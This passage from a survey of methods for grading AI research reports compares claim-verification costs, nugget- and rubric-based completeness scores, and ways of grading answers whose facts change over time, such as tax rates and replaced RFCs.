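The 621 sentences also weren't typical. The researchers had planted errors in 120 of them and chosen many of the others because they were important or had been flagged by an automatic checker, so the error rates in the table could be quite different on an ordinary report. Still, DeepFact-Eval's lead over GPT-Researcher is too large to be explained by which reports they chose, since resampling the reports gave a 95% confidence interval of 7 to 23 points for the lead.

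DeepFact-Eval's accuracy also depends on the model it uses. It rose to 87.2% when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4.1, and fell to 72.5% with the smaller open model Qwen3-32B.

### What a 100-claim report costs

At $1.16 a claim, checking a report with 100 claims costs $116. Most of that is for reading, since the verifier processes about half a million tokens per claim. Checking related claims together lets it reuse the same documents, which lowers the total to $30 with groups of five and $21 with groups of ten. These figures use OpenAI's prices from December 2025.

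All of the accuracy lost by checking claims in groups of five is in specificity, which falls from about 76% to 62%, while sensitivity stays at 88.2%. Huang and colleagues describe the loss from grouping as minor. If 90 of the 100 claims are true, 10 are false, and the error rates in the table hold, the verifier catches an average of 7.6 false claims when it checks them one at a time and 6.2 when it checks them in groups of five. Checking one at a time costs $86 more, or about $61 for each of the 1.4 additional false claims caught. That is cheap if a false claim could lead to a bad investment or a wrong dose, but expensive for casual reading.

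Either way, someone has to deal with false alarms. The individual checks also reject about 11 true claims, so more than half of the roughly 18 claims they flag are true, and measured truthfulness is 82% instead of 90%.

Checking every statement becomes expensive when researchers compare systems. Wang and colleagues' 900 reports contained about 50,000 statements. Checking them all with DeepFact-Eval would cost about $58,000, or about $15,000 if it checked the statements in groups of five.

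### How much the score depends on the scoring rules

Even if a checker never made a mistake, its score would depend on how finely it splits the claims. The KPMG sentence scores 67% when its three claims count separately. Under Huang and colleagues' rule, one false part makes the whole sentence false, so it scores 0%. Under a majority vote, it scores 100%. *CREDENCE* (2026), a study of claim splitting, describes both a majority vote and a strict rule under which one refuted part refutes the whole claim. If 90% of the claims in a longer report are true, each sentence contains three claims, and the errors fall at random, only about 73% of the sentences are entirely true (0.9³).

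Different models also split the same text differently. In two reports, Han and colleagues found that people extracted 7.2 claims per paragraph, GPT-5.2 extracted 7.9, and the cheaper GPT-5-mini extracted 5.2. The models' counts depended partly on how many sentences they processed at once. GPT-5-mini still covered 91% of the claims that people had found, so it must often have combined several into one. When Amatya and colleagues ran the same program, VeriScore, twice on the same answers, it produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. The results in *CREDENCE* suggest that splitting too finely adds noise.

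How "Unknown" statements are treated can change the score even more. Wang and colleagues count them as failures. The second column below leaves them out and recomputes each system's score from Wang and colleagues' counts of Right and Wrong statements.

| System | Unknown counts as false | Unknown left out |
|---|---|---|
| Manus | 82.3% | 95.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.6% | 94.1% |
| DeepSeek | 76.4% | 91.4% |
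| OpenAI | 76.2% | 92.8% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.4% | 89.0% |
| Doubao | 69.5% | 88.3% |
| Grok 4 | 61.8% | 84.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 60.7% | 85.0% |
| Perplexity | 58.9% | 79.9% |

Leaving out Unknown verdicts raises every score by 13 to 24 points and swaps the ranks of DeepSeek and OpenAI, and of Grok and Claude. Neither column gives the actual share of true statements. Even if every Right and Wrong verdict for Claude's reports is correct, that share could range from 61% (if every Unknown statement is false) to 89% (if every one is true).

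Leaving Unknown claims out is the riskier choice, because invented facts often end up labelled Unknown. Before UBS commented on the KPMG study, a search would probably have found no page denying that the bank used AI agents for compliance monitoring. A checker that ignores Unknown claims would not penalize this invention. But counting Unknown as false penalizes reports for true facts from paywalled journals or obscure archives. Wang and colleagues avoid the problem by publishing all three counts.

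Most scores also give a trivial claim as much weight as a central one. Suppose a report has 10 central claims, which its conclusion depends on, and 90 background claims, and four in each group are false. Its truthfulness score is 92%, although 40% of its central claims are false. If each central claim counts five times as much as a background claim, the score falls to 83%.

Huang and colleagues already rate each claim's importance from 1 (irrelevant or redundant) to 5 (essential to the report's argument). They use the ratings to decide which claims experts should check, but the ratings could also be used to weight the claims in the score. Readers with different purposes might reasonably choose different weights. A simpler option is to report the truthfulness of the central claims separately, which would be 60% in this example.

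## How can completeness be scored without a list of what belongs in the report?

A checker can test each sentence in a report for truth, but can't identify omissions until someone has decided what the report should have contained.

Scoring completeness is worthwhile because omissions are common. In *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation*, Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models 1,813 everyday research questions, such as what dish a photograph shows and how to prepare it. Their benchmark, GAMUT, lists the items a complete answer should contain. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, left out 29% of the items and contradicted only 4%.

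People, models or both can write the list of what belongs in a report, but the cheapest method replaces it with a number.

### A target number of facts

The first section's score with a target of *K* claims is called F1@K, and *VERISCORE* (2024) adopted it from the SAFE paper. It is the harmonic mean of the share of a report's claims that are supported (*S*/*T*) and recall (*S*/*K*, capped at 1).

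The difficulty is choosing *K*. *VERISCORE* uses the median number of facts in all the tested models' answers to questions in the same field. *K* therefore measures how much these models usually write, which may have little to do with how much a question requires. If *K* is 40 and adding several wordy models to the test raises the median to 60, the same report with 40 supported claims falls from 100% recall to 67%. *K* also doesn't reveal when every model omits the same important fact.

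Researchers define *K* differently. *Only Say What You Know* (2026) uses the same scoring method but sets *K* to the median number of supported claims rather than of all claims. If a typical answer has 40 claims, 30 of them supported, *K* is 30 under this definition instead of 40, which raises that answer's score from 0.75 to 0.86.

*Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) drops the recall formula because *K* is a poor estimate of how many claims to expect. It reports the number of supported claims directly and tests helpfulness separately, so that a model can't do well by stating true but irrelevant facts, as it can under F1@K.

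### Two reports on the KPMG study

Suppose a reader asks what was wrong with KPMG's study of AI agents and how KPMG responded. An assessor decides that a good answer needs five nuggets:

1. Only five of the 45 endnotes cited a real source accurately.
2. About half of the claims with endnotes appeared to be fake or misattributed.
3. UBS and other organizations disowned the claims about them.
4. KPMG took the study off its websites.
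5. KPMG began an investigation.

Nugget recall is the number of these nuggets in the report divided by the number on the list. Report A makes five claims, all true, and four of them supply nuggets. Report B makes 20 claims, 18 of them true, but most describe KPMG's history and services, and only two supply nuggets. With *K* set at 10, the scores are:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| True claims | 5 of 5 | 18 of 20 |
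| F1@K | 0.67 | 0.95 |
| Nugget recall | 80% | 40% |

Report B scores much higher than Report A on F1@K but lower on nugget recall. Anyone who wanted an answer to the question would prefer Report A.

A weakness of nugget recall is that the ranking of reports depends on which nuggets the assessor lists and how much each one counts. Suppose a second assessor adds three background nuggets, such as the month of publication, and Report B contains all three while Report A contains none. Report B now leads by five nuggets to four. If the background nuggets count half as much as the others, Report A leads again, with 62% to 54%.

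### Nuggets written by people

The nugget method dates from 2003, when assessors used it at TREC, an annual evaluation of search systems run by the US standards institute NIST. An assessor reads the relevant documents and lists the facts, called nuggets, a good answer should contain, marking each one "vital" or "okay". The assessor then reads every answer and records which nuggets it contains. A common score is the share of vital nuggets an answer fully covers.

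Mayfield and colleagues adapted the method to research reports in a framework called ARGUE. Each question can have several accepted answers, and each answer has links to the documents that support it. In their example, a Hollywood reporter wants to know when *Avatar* and *Avengers: Endgame* each held the record for the highest-grossing film. One nugget is the question of when *Avatar* regained the title, and "2021", "March 2021" and "March 13, 2021" are all accepted answers. The assessor has to include the precise answers as well as the general ones, because a judge who has only "June" on the list can't tell a correct "26 June" from an incorrect "12 June".

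Mayfield and colleagues treat nuggets as one person's opinion of what matters. They therefore want the person who wrote the request to choose the nuggets, and they advise against penalizing an accurate, properly cited sentence that matches no nugget, since another assessor might have listed that information. A length limit keeps systems from padding reports with every fact they can find.

Earlier research cited by Mayfield and colleagues found that people wrote very different summaries of the same material. The "pyramid" method turns this disagreement into weights. Several people each write a summary, and a fact that appears in four summaries counts four times as much as a fact in only one. This is probably the fairest way to build a list of what belongs in a report, but it multiplies the work.

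*The Great Nugget Recall* (Pradeep, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports that NIST assessors took about 2.5 hours to write the list of nuggets for each topic, after they had identified the relevant documents. At that rate, a test with 100 topics would need about 250 hours of work before anyone graded a report.

Once the nuggets are prepared, organizers can save some work by having a model match them to the reports. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 RAGTIME Track* (2026) describes a test of report-writing systems in which people prepared the nuggets for every topic. People also matched the nuggets to short reports of up to 2,000 characters, but a Llama model matched them to reports of up to 10,000 characters.

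### Nuggets written by models

Pradeep and colleagues automated both stages in a program called AutoNuggetizer:

1. One model selects passages that are relevant to the question.
2. GPT-4o reads the passages in turn and keeps updating a list of up to 30 nuggets.
3. GPT-4o labels each nugget "vital" or "okay", and the program keeps the 20 most important.
4. GPT-4o decides whether each answer covers each nugget fully, partly or not at all.

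The second step can lose information, because the model may drop an important early nugget when it rewrites the list. *RAVine* (Xu, Long and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by extracting nuggets from one web page at a time and then merging similar ones. Most questions have no fixed limit on the number of nuggets. Each nugget is linked to its source pages, so the program can check in the same pass whether the report cited one of them.

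RAVine gives full credit for a nugget that the report covers, half credit for partial coverage, and half weight to "okay" nuggets. If *V* and *O* are the numbers of vital and okay nuggets on the list,

completeness = (credit for vital nuggets + 0.5 × credit for okay nuggets) / (*V* + 0.5 × *O*).

This is the weighting that put Report A back in front in the KPMG example.

*DoGMaTiQ* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) generates nuggets in ARGUE's question-and-answer form. A model summarizes each document and writes one to six questions with answers. The program then merges questions that mean the same thing. If one document gives the height of the Statue of Liberty as 305 feet and another as 93 meters, the result is one nugget with two accepted answers, whereas a list of plain statements could have counted the height twice.

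DoGMaTiQ usually produces far more than 20 nuggets, so a small statistical model selects the final 20 using 19 measures of quality, such as clarity and relevance to the reader's goal. Li and colleagues trained this model on nuggets that people had written for earlier evaluations.

Weights can also be finer than "vital" and "okay". In *Beyond Precision*, Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026) have a model rate each fact from 1 to 5 on both its relevance to the question and its importance to the topic. They rescale both ratings to run from 0 to 1 and add them. A fact with two 5s has a weight of 2, one with two 3s has a weight of 1, and one with two 1s has a weight of 0. If the list contained only these three facts, a report with just the first would score 67%.

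All of these lists depend on what the search found. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that missing or conflicting documents can distort the results, and their figures for biographies suggest this may have happened. The evidence they retrieved supported only 6% to 14% of the claims that six models made about people with Wikipedia articles. Some of those models were small and error-prone, but it is hard to believe that around nine claims in ten were wrong. The models' recall scores, between 3% and 11%, are also doubtful because they were measured against the same evidence.

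### Rubrics for analysis and open-ended questions

Nuggets work well for facts, but a research report may also need to compare options, explain a cause or point out a risk that the reader didn't ask about. A rubric can include these requirements.

Sharma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RESEARCHRUBRICS*, had people write 2,593 criteria for 101 research tasks. The work took more than 2,800 hours, or about 28 hours per task. Each criterion has a weight from −5 to 5, with negative weights for faults. A judge gives 1 if the report meets the criterion, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

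sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights.

One task is to assess whether social media has done more good than harm. Covering at least five areas of society earns 5 points, discussing regulation earns 3, and making sweeping claims about mental health without citations loses 4. Suppose a report covers the five areas, ignores regulation and makes some sweeping claims, which the judge marks as partly meeting the negative criterion. It gets 5 + 0 − 2 = 3 points out of a possible 8, or 38%.

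If the judge can answer only yes or no, the partial fault counts as no fault and the score rises to 63%. That looks too generous, but yes-or-no verdicts are more reliable. Agreement between judges and people, measured by macro F1 on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.72 to 0.76 with two possible verdicts and 0.53 to 0.57 with three.

Google's deep research system scored highest, with 67.7%. Around half of all failures involved unstated requirements or combining information from several sources, and a list of separate facts would probably miss these failures. Some criteria concern writing style or following instructions, so the score doesn't measure completeness alone. The "experts" had strong science or engineering backgrounds and chose familiar subjects, but they weren't specialists in the topic of each task.

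A fixed list of criteria works poorly for questions with many acceptable answers. If someone asks which dishes use a certain ingredient, a good answer names several, but no particular dish is essential. Chen and colleagues address this in GAMUT with "at least *N* of the following" checks. For a list of seven dishes, an answer passes the main check by naming any two, and each listed dish also earns a smaller credit. Naming a valid eighth dish doesn't change the score. About 86% of the questions needed such a check.

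GAMUT also separates omissions from errors. If a report meets *M* checks, partly meets *P*, misses *S* and contradicts *C*, its score is

(*M* + 0.5*P* − 2*C*) / (*M* + *P* + *S* + 2*C*).

A report that meets seven of ten checks and leaves out the other three scores 70%. If it gets one of those three wrong instead, its score falls to 5/11, or 45%. The final score is a weighted average over essential items (60%), valuable additions (30%) and background (10%), so a report that covers all the essentials and nothing else scores 60%.

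Gemini 3.1 Pro drafted GAMUT's rubrics, and a small team of trained people revised them. Chen and colleagues had first tried a general pool of annotators, who could not improve on the drafts. The drafts may have been good, or people who start from a fluent draft may find it hard to notice what is missing. Gemini 3.1 Pro also came first in the test. A judge model from another company produced exactly the same ranking. This is reassuring about the grading, but the second judge used the same rubrics, so this check couldn't reveal a bias in them.

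### Lists taken from expert reports

Another way to find out what belongs in a report is to look at what experts included in theirs. *ReportBench* uses published survey papers on 100 academic topics. For each survey, a model writes a research task that the survey would answer, and a program compares the papers the AI system cites with the survey's reference list. Recall is the share of the survey's references that the system also cites.

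The resulting scores are low, at 3.3% for OpenAI's deep research system and 3.6% for Google's. The surveys had 153 references on average, while OpenAI's reports had about 10, so even a report whose references all appeared in the survey would have scored less than 7%. *ReportBench* treats recall as a secondary signal, partly because surveys often cite several papers for the same point. Recall is also a poor measure of content, since two reports can take the same fact from different papers.

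*RubricAtlas* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares what experts analyze instead of what they cite. The researchers, a different team from the one that built DeepResearchEval, collected 3,079 Chinese financial reports and sorted them into 99 types, such as studies of how oil and gas producers operate. For each type, models extracted the questions that reports on different companies had in common, such as what gives a producer an advantage over its competitors and whether the advantage will last. Models then divided the questions into 8,160 yes-or-no checks, each of which applies to any new report of the same type.

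Relying on one expert report to decide what belongs is risky. Wang and colleagues found that a typical expert report addressed only 54% of the questions for its type, while three together covered 79% and ten covered 96%. When they graded AI systems only on the questions that one expert report had addressed, average completeness rose by 10.5 points, compared with 1.2 points for the same number of randomly chosen questions. Part of the 10.5-point rise occurred because single reports favor common questions, on which AI systems also do better.

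Wang and colleagues also tested whether omissions lower the score. When they deleted every passage that answered a particular question, the average score on that question fell from 0.64 to 0.21 with one judge and from 0.57 to 0.19 with another. Adding 40% more text on an unrelated subject did not detectably raise the score, although the test was too small to rule out a gain of up to about three points. By contrast, padding can raise F1@K. The deletion test needs no human labels, so it is also useful for checking other completeness scores.

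RubricAtlas has two limits. It doesn't check the facts in an analysis, so a comparison with false figures can count toward completeness. And the frequency of a question in expert reports shows that analysts usually address it, but not necessarily that readers need it.

### Do model-written lists match human ones?

F1@K, AutoNuggetizer and the method of Jafari and colleagues can score a new question without human work. DoGMaTiQ can too, although earlier human lists shaped its choice of nuggets. RAVine took its passages from a TREC collection with existing relevance labels, so a new question would need an automatic way to find relevant passages. RubricAtlas needs no new labels within its 99 types, but a new type requires expert reports. In ARGUE, ResearchRubrics and GAMUT, people write or revise the list.

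Researchers usually test automatic lists by ranking many systems twice, once with the automatic method and once with a method that involves people. They compare the rankings using Kendall's τ (tau), which is 1 when the rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. If there are no ties, the fraction of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order is (1 + τ)/2.

| Automatic method | Compared with | Kendall's τ | Pairs in the same order |
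|---|---|---|---|
| AutoNuggetizer | Human-edited nuggets, human matching | 0.89 | 94% |
| AutoNuggetizer | Human nuggets, human matching | 0.73 | 86% |
| DoGMaTiQ nuggets, automatic matching | Human nuggets, automatic matching | 0.73 | 87% |
| DoGMaTiQ nuggets, automatic matching | Human nuggets, human matching (2024 test) | 0.59 | 79% |
| DoGMaTiQ nuggets, automatic matching | Human nuggets, human matching (2025 test) | 0.51 | 75% |

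The first result is probably too favorable, because the assessors edited a model's draft instead of starting from scratch. The second comparison used 20 topics instead of 36, which explains some of the difference. When Pradeep and colleagues used only 20 of the topics with human-edited nuggets, τ fell from 0.89 to 0.83. The rest of the gap may reflect real differences between the lists that people and models write.

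In the DoGMaTiQ tests, most of the disagreement came from having a model decide which nuggets each report contained, not from using a model-written list. Human nuggets with automatic matching reached a τ of only 0.63 in the 2024 test and 0.58 in the 2025 test. Replacing the human list with a model's lowered τ by another 0.04 and 0.07.

The choice of nuggets still mattered. In the third comparison, DoGMaTiQ's selection reached a τ of 0.73, while 20 nuggets chosen at random from the same candidates reached 0.59. Choosing the facts that appeared in the most documents reached only 0.54, so repetition on the web was a poor guide to importance. The model that wrote the nuggets mattered most. When Llama replaced Claude, τ fell to 0.32, partly because some of the competing systems had used Llama to write reports around their own nuggets.

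These figures are for scores averaged over many questions, and agreement on a single question is much weaker. For AutoNuggetizer, the average τ within a topic was between 0.36 and 0.54, so about a quarter to a third of pairs were in the wrong order. Pradeep and colleagues therefore consider the method inadequate for diagnosing individual answers. Keeping the human-edited nuggets and automating only the matching raised the average from 0.49 to 0.66, which is a good reason to spend human time on the list if the budget is limited.

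Two lists can also produce similar rankings without containing the same items. Li and colleagues compared ten human nuggets about the Murchison meteorite with the closest ones from DoGMaTiQ. Only two pairs asked for the same information, though many of the others shared a subject, such as the meteorite's composition. A system that researches a topic well will tend to score well on either list, but the omissions a reader finds in a particular report will depend on which list is used.

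A high τ can also come from easy comparisons between weak and strong systems. Li and colleagues cite a study of 75 systems in which such comparisons raised the overall τ between human and automatic rankings to 0.89. Among the top 20 systems, it was only 0.51. DoGMaTiQ's agreement was still 0.75 on 12 entries that the competing teams had marked as their highest priority, but those weren't necessarily the best 12.

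### Estimating what every report missed

A list made from retrieved documents can't include a fact that no search found. Ecologists have a similar problem when they count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and release them, then catch a second batch and count how many are marked. This method, called capture-recapture, can also give a rough estimate of how many facts a set of reports has missed.

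Suppose two AI systems answer the same question. After a verifier has removed the false and irrelevant claims, the first report contains 40 facts and the second contains 30, with 20 in common. The second system found 20 of the first system's 40 facts, or half. If it also found half of all the relevant facts, its 30 facts are half of the total:

total = 40 × 30 / 20 = 60.

The two reports contain 50 different facts between them, out of an estimated total of 60, so about 10 are probably missing from both. The first report's estimated completeness is therefore 40/60, or 67%, and the second's is 30/60, or 50%, and neither estimate requires a list of what belonged in the answer.

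The calculation assumes that the two systems search independently. But they may use the same search engine and read the same top results, which makes the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Suppose another 40 relevant facts appear only in subscription journals that neither system can open. The true total is then 100 and the first report's real completeness is 40%, but the estimated total remains 60.

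Even human experts don't choose their material independently. In RubricAtlas, a single report covered 51% of the questions on average. If experts chose questions independently, three reports together would cover about 88% (1 − 0.49³), but the actual figure was 79%. Some of this gap may come from averaging over very different types of report. Still, two AI systems with the same search engine could easily overlap more than two analysts at different banks.

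Some mistakes raise the estimate instead. If the judge fails to match 4 of the 20 shared facts because the reports word them differently, the estimated total rises to 75. False claims that the verifier misses also raise the estimate, since an invented fact will usually appear in only one report. With counts this small, chance alone could move the estimate by about 10 facts in either direction.

The estimate is more useful if the systems use different search engines or search in different languages. A third report can test it. If the third report adds 15 relevant facts that neither of the first two contained, those two missed at least 15, so an estimate of 10 was too low.

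## How should answers be graded when the facts change?

A claim can be true when a system writes a report and false when someone grades it. The UK's higher rate of capital gains tax on shares rose from 20% to 24% on October 30, 2024. When the consumer organization Which? later asked chatbots how to calculate the tax, Microsoft's Copilot and Google's AI Overviews both quoted rates that had not applied since that month. To grade such an answer, the grader has to know which rate applied on which date. Graders can get this wrong in at least four ways.

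| Problem | Report | Grader | Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer key | March 2025: "The rate is 24%" | Uses a key from summer 2024, which gives 20% | Rejects a true claim |
| Old training knowledge | March 2025: "The rate is 24%" | Relies on training data that ends in early 2024 | Rejects a true claim |
| Evidence newer than the report | September 2024: "The rate is 20%" | Finds a 2025 page that gives 24% | Rejects a claim that was true when written |
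| No date | Undated: "The rate is 20%" | Has to guess when the claim was meant to apply | Could go wrong either way |

A grader with outdated information also accepts outdated claims, so it can rank reports in the wrong order. Suppose two reports each make 100 claims, 10 of them about facts that have changed since the grader's training, and both get the other 90 right. If one report gives the new values and the other gives the old ones, the grader scores the correct report 90% and the outdated report 100%.

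### Strict and relaxed grading in FreshQA

*FreshLLMs* (Vu, Iyyer and colleagues, 2023) introduced FreshQA, an early test built around changing facts. Its 600 questions fall into four groups. Answers in the first group almost never change, such as the breed of dog Queen Elizabeth II was famous for keeping. Answers in the second change over several years (how many models Tesla sells), and those in the third change within a year (Brad Pitt's latest film). Questions in the fourth group have false premises, such as a request for the text of a tweet that Donald Trump never sent.

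The researchers graded each response in two ways. Relaxed grading checks only the main answer and tolerates outdated details that don't affect it. Strict grading gives no credit if any fact in the response is wrong or out of date. A response with a warning such as "as of my knowledge cutoff" passes strict grading only if the answer clearly hasn't changed since the cutoff.

In April 2023, the highest overall accuracy without web access was 46.4% under relaxed grading and 32.0% under strict grading. Adding search results to GPT-4's prompt raised its score by 33 points under relaxed grading and 49 under strict. Those models are long obsolete, but the distinction between relaxed and strict grading is still useful. Strict grading doesn't suit long reports, though, because if each of 100 claims has an independent 99% chance of being right, only 37% of reports would pass.

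An outdated answer can also become right again. *Succession* won the Emmy for best drama in 2020 and was again the most recent winner when Vu and colleagues wrote their paper. A model trained in 2021 could therefore have named the right show without any data on the latest awards.

### When the judge's knowledge is out of date

A judge with an up-to-date answer key can still grade incorrectly if the key conflicts with what the judge learned in training. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Judging Against the Reference*, tested this by replacing correct answers in the key with wrong ones. For one question about a goalkeeper, they replaced Gianluigi Buffon with either Jens Lehmann, a plausible alternative, or Joyce John II, who isn't a footballer. The judge's task was to compare each answer with the key, so it should have accepted the new name and rejected Buffon.

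Replacing the reference answers to FreshQA questions with random ones lowered GPT-4o's grading accuracy from 97.1% to 64.3%. Plausible replacements lowered it from 98.0% to 89.6%. The plausible replacements are probably the better guide to real updates, which usually replace an answer with a similar one, such as one politician with another as prime minister. Even with plausible replacements, GPT-4o may have rejected up to 21% of the answers that matched the new key, since half the test answers matched it and most of the additional mistakes were rejections of matching answers. Fast-changing facts caused less trouble than stable ones, perhaps because the judges had weaker prior knowledge of them.

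More forceful instructions reduced GPT-4o's drop on the plausible replacements only slightly, from 8.4 points to 7.4. This casts doubt on graders that rely on such instructions. For example, *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026) instructs its judge not to replace the reference answers with newer facts.

GPT-5 did much better, losing 2.4 points with random replacements and 0.3 with plausible ones. *Task Matters* (2025) suggests that stronger models might make the problem worse, but it bases this on GPT-5.2's results on a different task. The direct test of GPT-5 as a judge is better evidence. A judge that follows the answer key this closely will also follow an outdated one, so keeping the key current becomes more important as judges improve.

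Without an answer key or search, a judge has little basis for grading answers about recent events. *RealFactBench* (2025) found that models' fact-checking performance fell sharply on claims from after their training. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) asked models legal questions that depended on recent amendments. ChatGPT-5.1 reached the right outcome about 40% of the time, but its legal reasoning was never correct. Many of the questions had only two possible answers, so it could have reached the right outcomes by guessing. The models seldom declined to answer.

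Models can reject some false claims about recent events by using general knowledge. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) asked a model to judge 800 false claims about events after its training cutoff and to state the basis for each verdict. The model lacked a reliable basis for judging 55% to 63% of the claims about events such as the Paris Olympics, but only 17% of those about the World Economic Forum, many of which resembled older conspiracy theories. A plausible error, such as an old tax rate, is much harder to reject this way, so a test built from outlandish falsehoods will make an outdated judge look better informed than it is.

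### Does search solve the problem?

Search can supply facts that the judge's training lacks, and *RealFactBench* describes a case in which search corrected a verdict. Without search, GPT-5.6 Luna answered only 24 of 103 open questions correctly in *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), a study of facts that changed after training. But even with search, a verifier has to realize that something may have changed, open the right page and compare the dates. If a report states that a minister will open a new hospital in May, a verifier might confirm that the opening is planned without checking whether the minister is still in office. *BlindToChange* (2026) tests for this kind of mistake by asking AI agents about people who have died or left office, sometimes without mentioning the change.

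Open web search can also bring in irrelevant material. In *CaseFacts* (2026), a test of legal fact-checking, a model scored slightly worse with search than without it. This was partly because the scoring penalized relevant-looking cases from outside a fixed list, so the result doesn't show that search made the verdicts much worse.

An official record of changes might seem a safer source than the open web. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define internet standards. The publisher's index lists which RFC replaced which, and when. For each of 48 replacements, the researchers asked which document specified a standard on a given date and wrote four answers:

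- The old document, on a date after its replacement (wrong).
- The new document, on the same date (right).
- The old document, on a date before its replacement (right).
- A different old document that a newer one had updated but not replaced (right).

The correct verdicts follow from the index, so nobody has to label the answers. A tax table would work just as well, since "20%" is right for September 2024 and wrong for November 2024. Testing the same answer on two dates exposes judges that reject anything old. An open model in the pilot study flagged nearly every old document, whatever the date.

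When the judges received the correct entry from the index, they caught 47 or 48 of the 48 wrong answers. The researchers then removed half of the replacements from the record, so it listed 24 outdated documents as still in force. The judges could also read the titles, dates and summaries of both documents. The table shows how many of these 24 wrong answers each judge caught.

| Judge | No record | Record: "in force" | Record: "no replacement recorded" | Record labeled unverified | Warning that record is incomplete |
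|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 6 | 18 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 10 | 24 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 11 | 17 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 5 |

All four judges did worse with the incomplete record than with no record. Removing a different random half of the replacements gave the same pattern. Adding a warning restored most of the lost catches for every judge except Gemma, but it also brought back false alarms. With no record, the judges wrongly flagged 6 to 9 of the 48 documents that a newer document had merely updated. With the warning, GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 and Gemini 6, the same numbers as with no record, so both were probably ignoring the record.

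Keeping the two checks separate seems better. A simple program can look up the record, while the judge examines the documents without seeing the record. A person then reviews the cases where the record lists a document as current but the judge marks it as outdated. In this test, a person would have reviewed 29 of Gemini's verdicts, 23 of which were real errors. These numbers are small and come from one type of document, and the judges may have relied on similar titles and summaries to spot replacements. News articles would offer fewer such clues.

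### Dating the claims, the evidence and the key

The basic remedy is to give every claim an "as of" date before looking for evidence. If the claim states a date, the grader uses that date. If it uses a word like "currently" or the present tense, the grader uses the date the system finished its research, which every report should state. *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) labels claims this way, judging each one as of a specified time.

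Completeness also has to be judged as of a specific date. A report written in May 2026 about KPMG's study could not have mentioned that KPMG later withdrew it. In *LifeSearch* (Wang, Jin and colleagues, 2026), experts wrote dates, units and permitted margins into the scoring criteria so that the judge wouldn't need to browse. A common failure among the research agents tested was using evidence from outside the requested period. Dated criteria don't remove every grading error, as the best judge agreed with the experts on only 84% of 402 criteria.

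The evidence needs its own cutoff date, which can differ from the date of the claim. For example, KPMG published its claims about UBS in October 2025, but the bank disputed them only after GPTZero's investigation in June 2026. The right verdict would probably have been "unknown" with evidence up to October 2025, but it is "false" with evidence up to June 2026. The early cutoff is fairer for judging the quality of the research, because no system could have found a statement that didn't exist yet. The later cutoff is better for deciding whether the claim was true, as long as the newer evidence describes the situation when the claim was made.

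Search results filtered by publication date can still include information added after the cutoff, because websites often update a page without changing its address. *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2026) tracked the pages that search engines return for different kinds of question. Even for questions with timeless answers, the pages had a half-life of 22 days, so about a fifth changed within a week. Many of these edits probably didn't affect the relevant fact, but a grader can't tell without the old version. The safest approach is to save a copy of each page during the research. If nobody saved a page, a web archive may have a copy from before the cutoff.

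An answer key should keep its old answers instead of overwriting them. For the capital gains tax example, it might look like this:

| Rate | Applies from | Applies until | Last checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | April 6, 2016 | October 29, 2024 | March 1, 2025 |
| 24% | October 30, 2024 | No end date found | March 1, 2025 |

The grader picks the row that covers the claim's date. The grader can't use the key to settle a claim about June 2025 until someone checks the rate again. Without the last column, "no end date found" could have the same effect as the gaps in Shah and colleagues' record.

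How often an answer should be rechecked depends on how fast the fact changes. Vu and colleagues gave each FreshQA question an expected review date and left out questions whose answers were likely to change more than once a week. DeepFact-Eval costs $1.16 a claim, so regrading a 100-claim report every week for a year would cost about $6,000. Checking the ten fastest-changing claims weekly and the rest every three months would cost about $1,000.

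The grader should keep the old verdict when it adds a new one. If the tax rate changes in April, a March report that gave the old rate was still right when it was written, but a reader in May needs to know that it is out of date. The grader should also record whether the verdict changed because the facts changed or because the first verdict was wrong, as can happen with DeepFact's revisable labels.

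### Full Fact's daily questions

The UK fact-checking charity Full Fact began publishing results in 2026 from a test that puts the same questions to leading chatbots every day. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* covers the first ten weeks. It scores answers on five criteria:

- **Factuality:** whether the claims are accurate and represent the evidence fairly.
- **Transparency:** whether the chatbot cites good sources, admits uncertainty and separates fact from opinion.
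- **Timeliness:** whether the information is current, and whether the chatbot recognizes when it might not be.
- **Consistency:** whether the answer stays materially the same over time and across different wordings.
- **Civic responsibility:** whether answers on democratic questions are balanced and avoid spreading misinformation.

In the first phase, the team graded repeated answers to 22 questions by hand against benchmark answers they had written. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the main false claims behind the more sensitive questions. But chatbots sometimes presented outdated information as current or missed a change in a policy or figure. Full Fact points out that such errors can do real harm when someone asks about their rights or entitlements.

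Several chatbots also gave a single answer for the whole UK when the rules differed between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. For example, NHS prescriptions are free in three of the four nations, while many adults in England pay for theirs, so the claim "prescriptions are free" needs a place as well as a date before anyone can grade it. Sources can add to the confusion. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI*, an audit of six chatbots on current news, found that the chatbots relied heavily on English-language sources even for news in other languages, and that those sources may report different figures.

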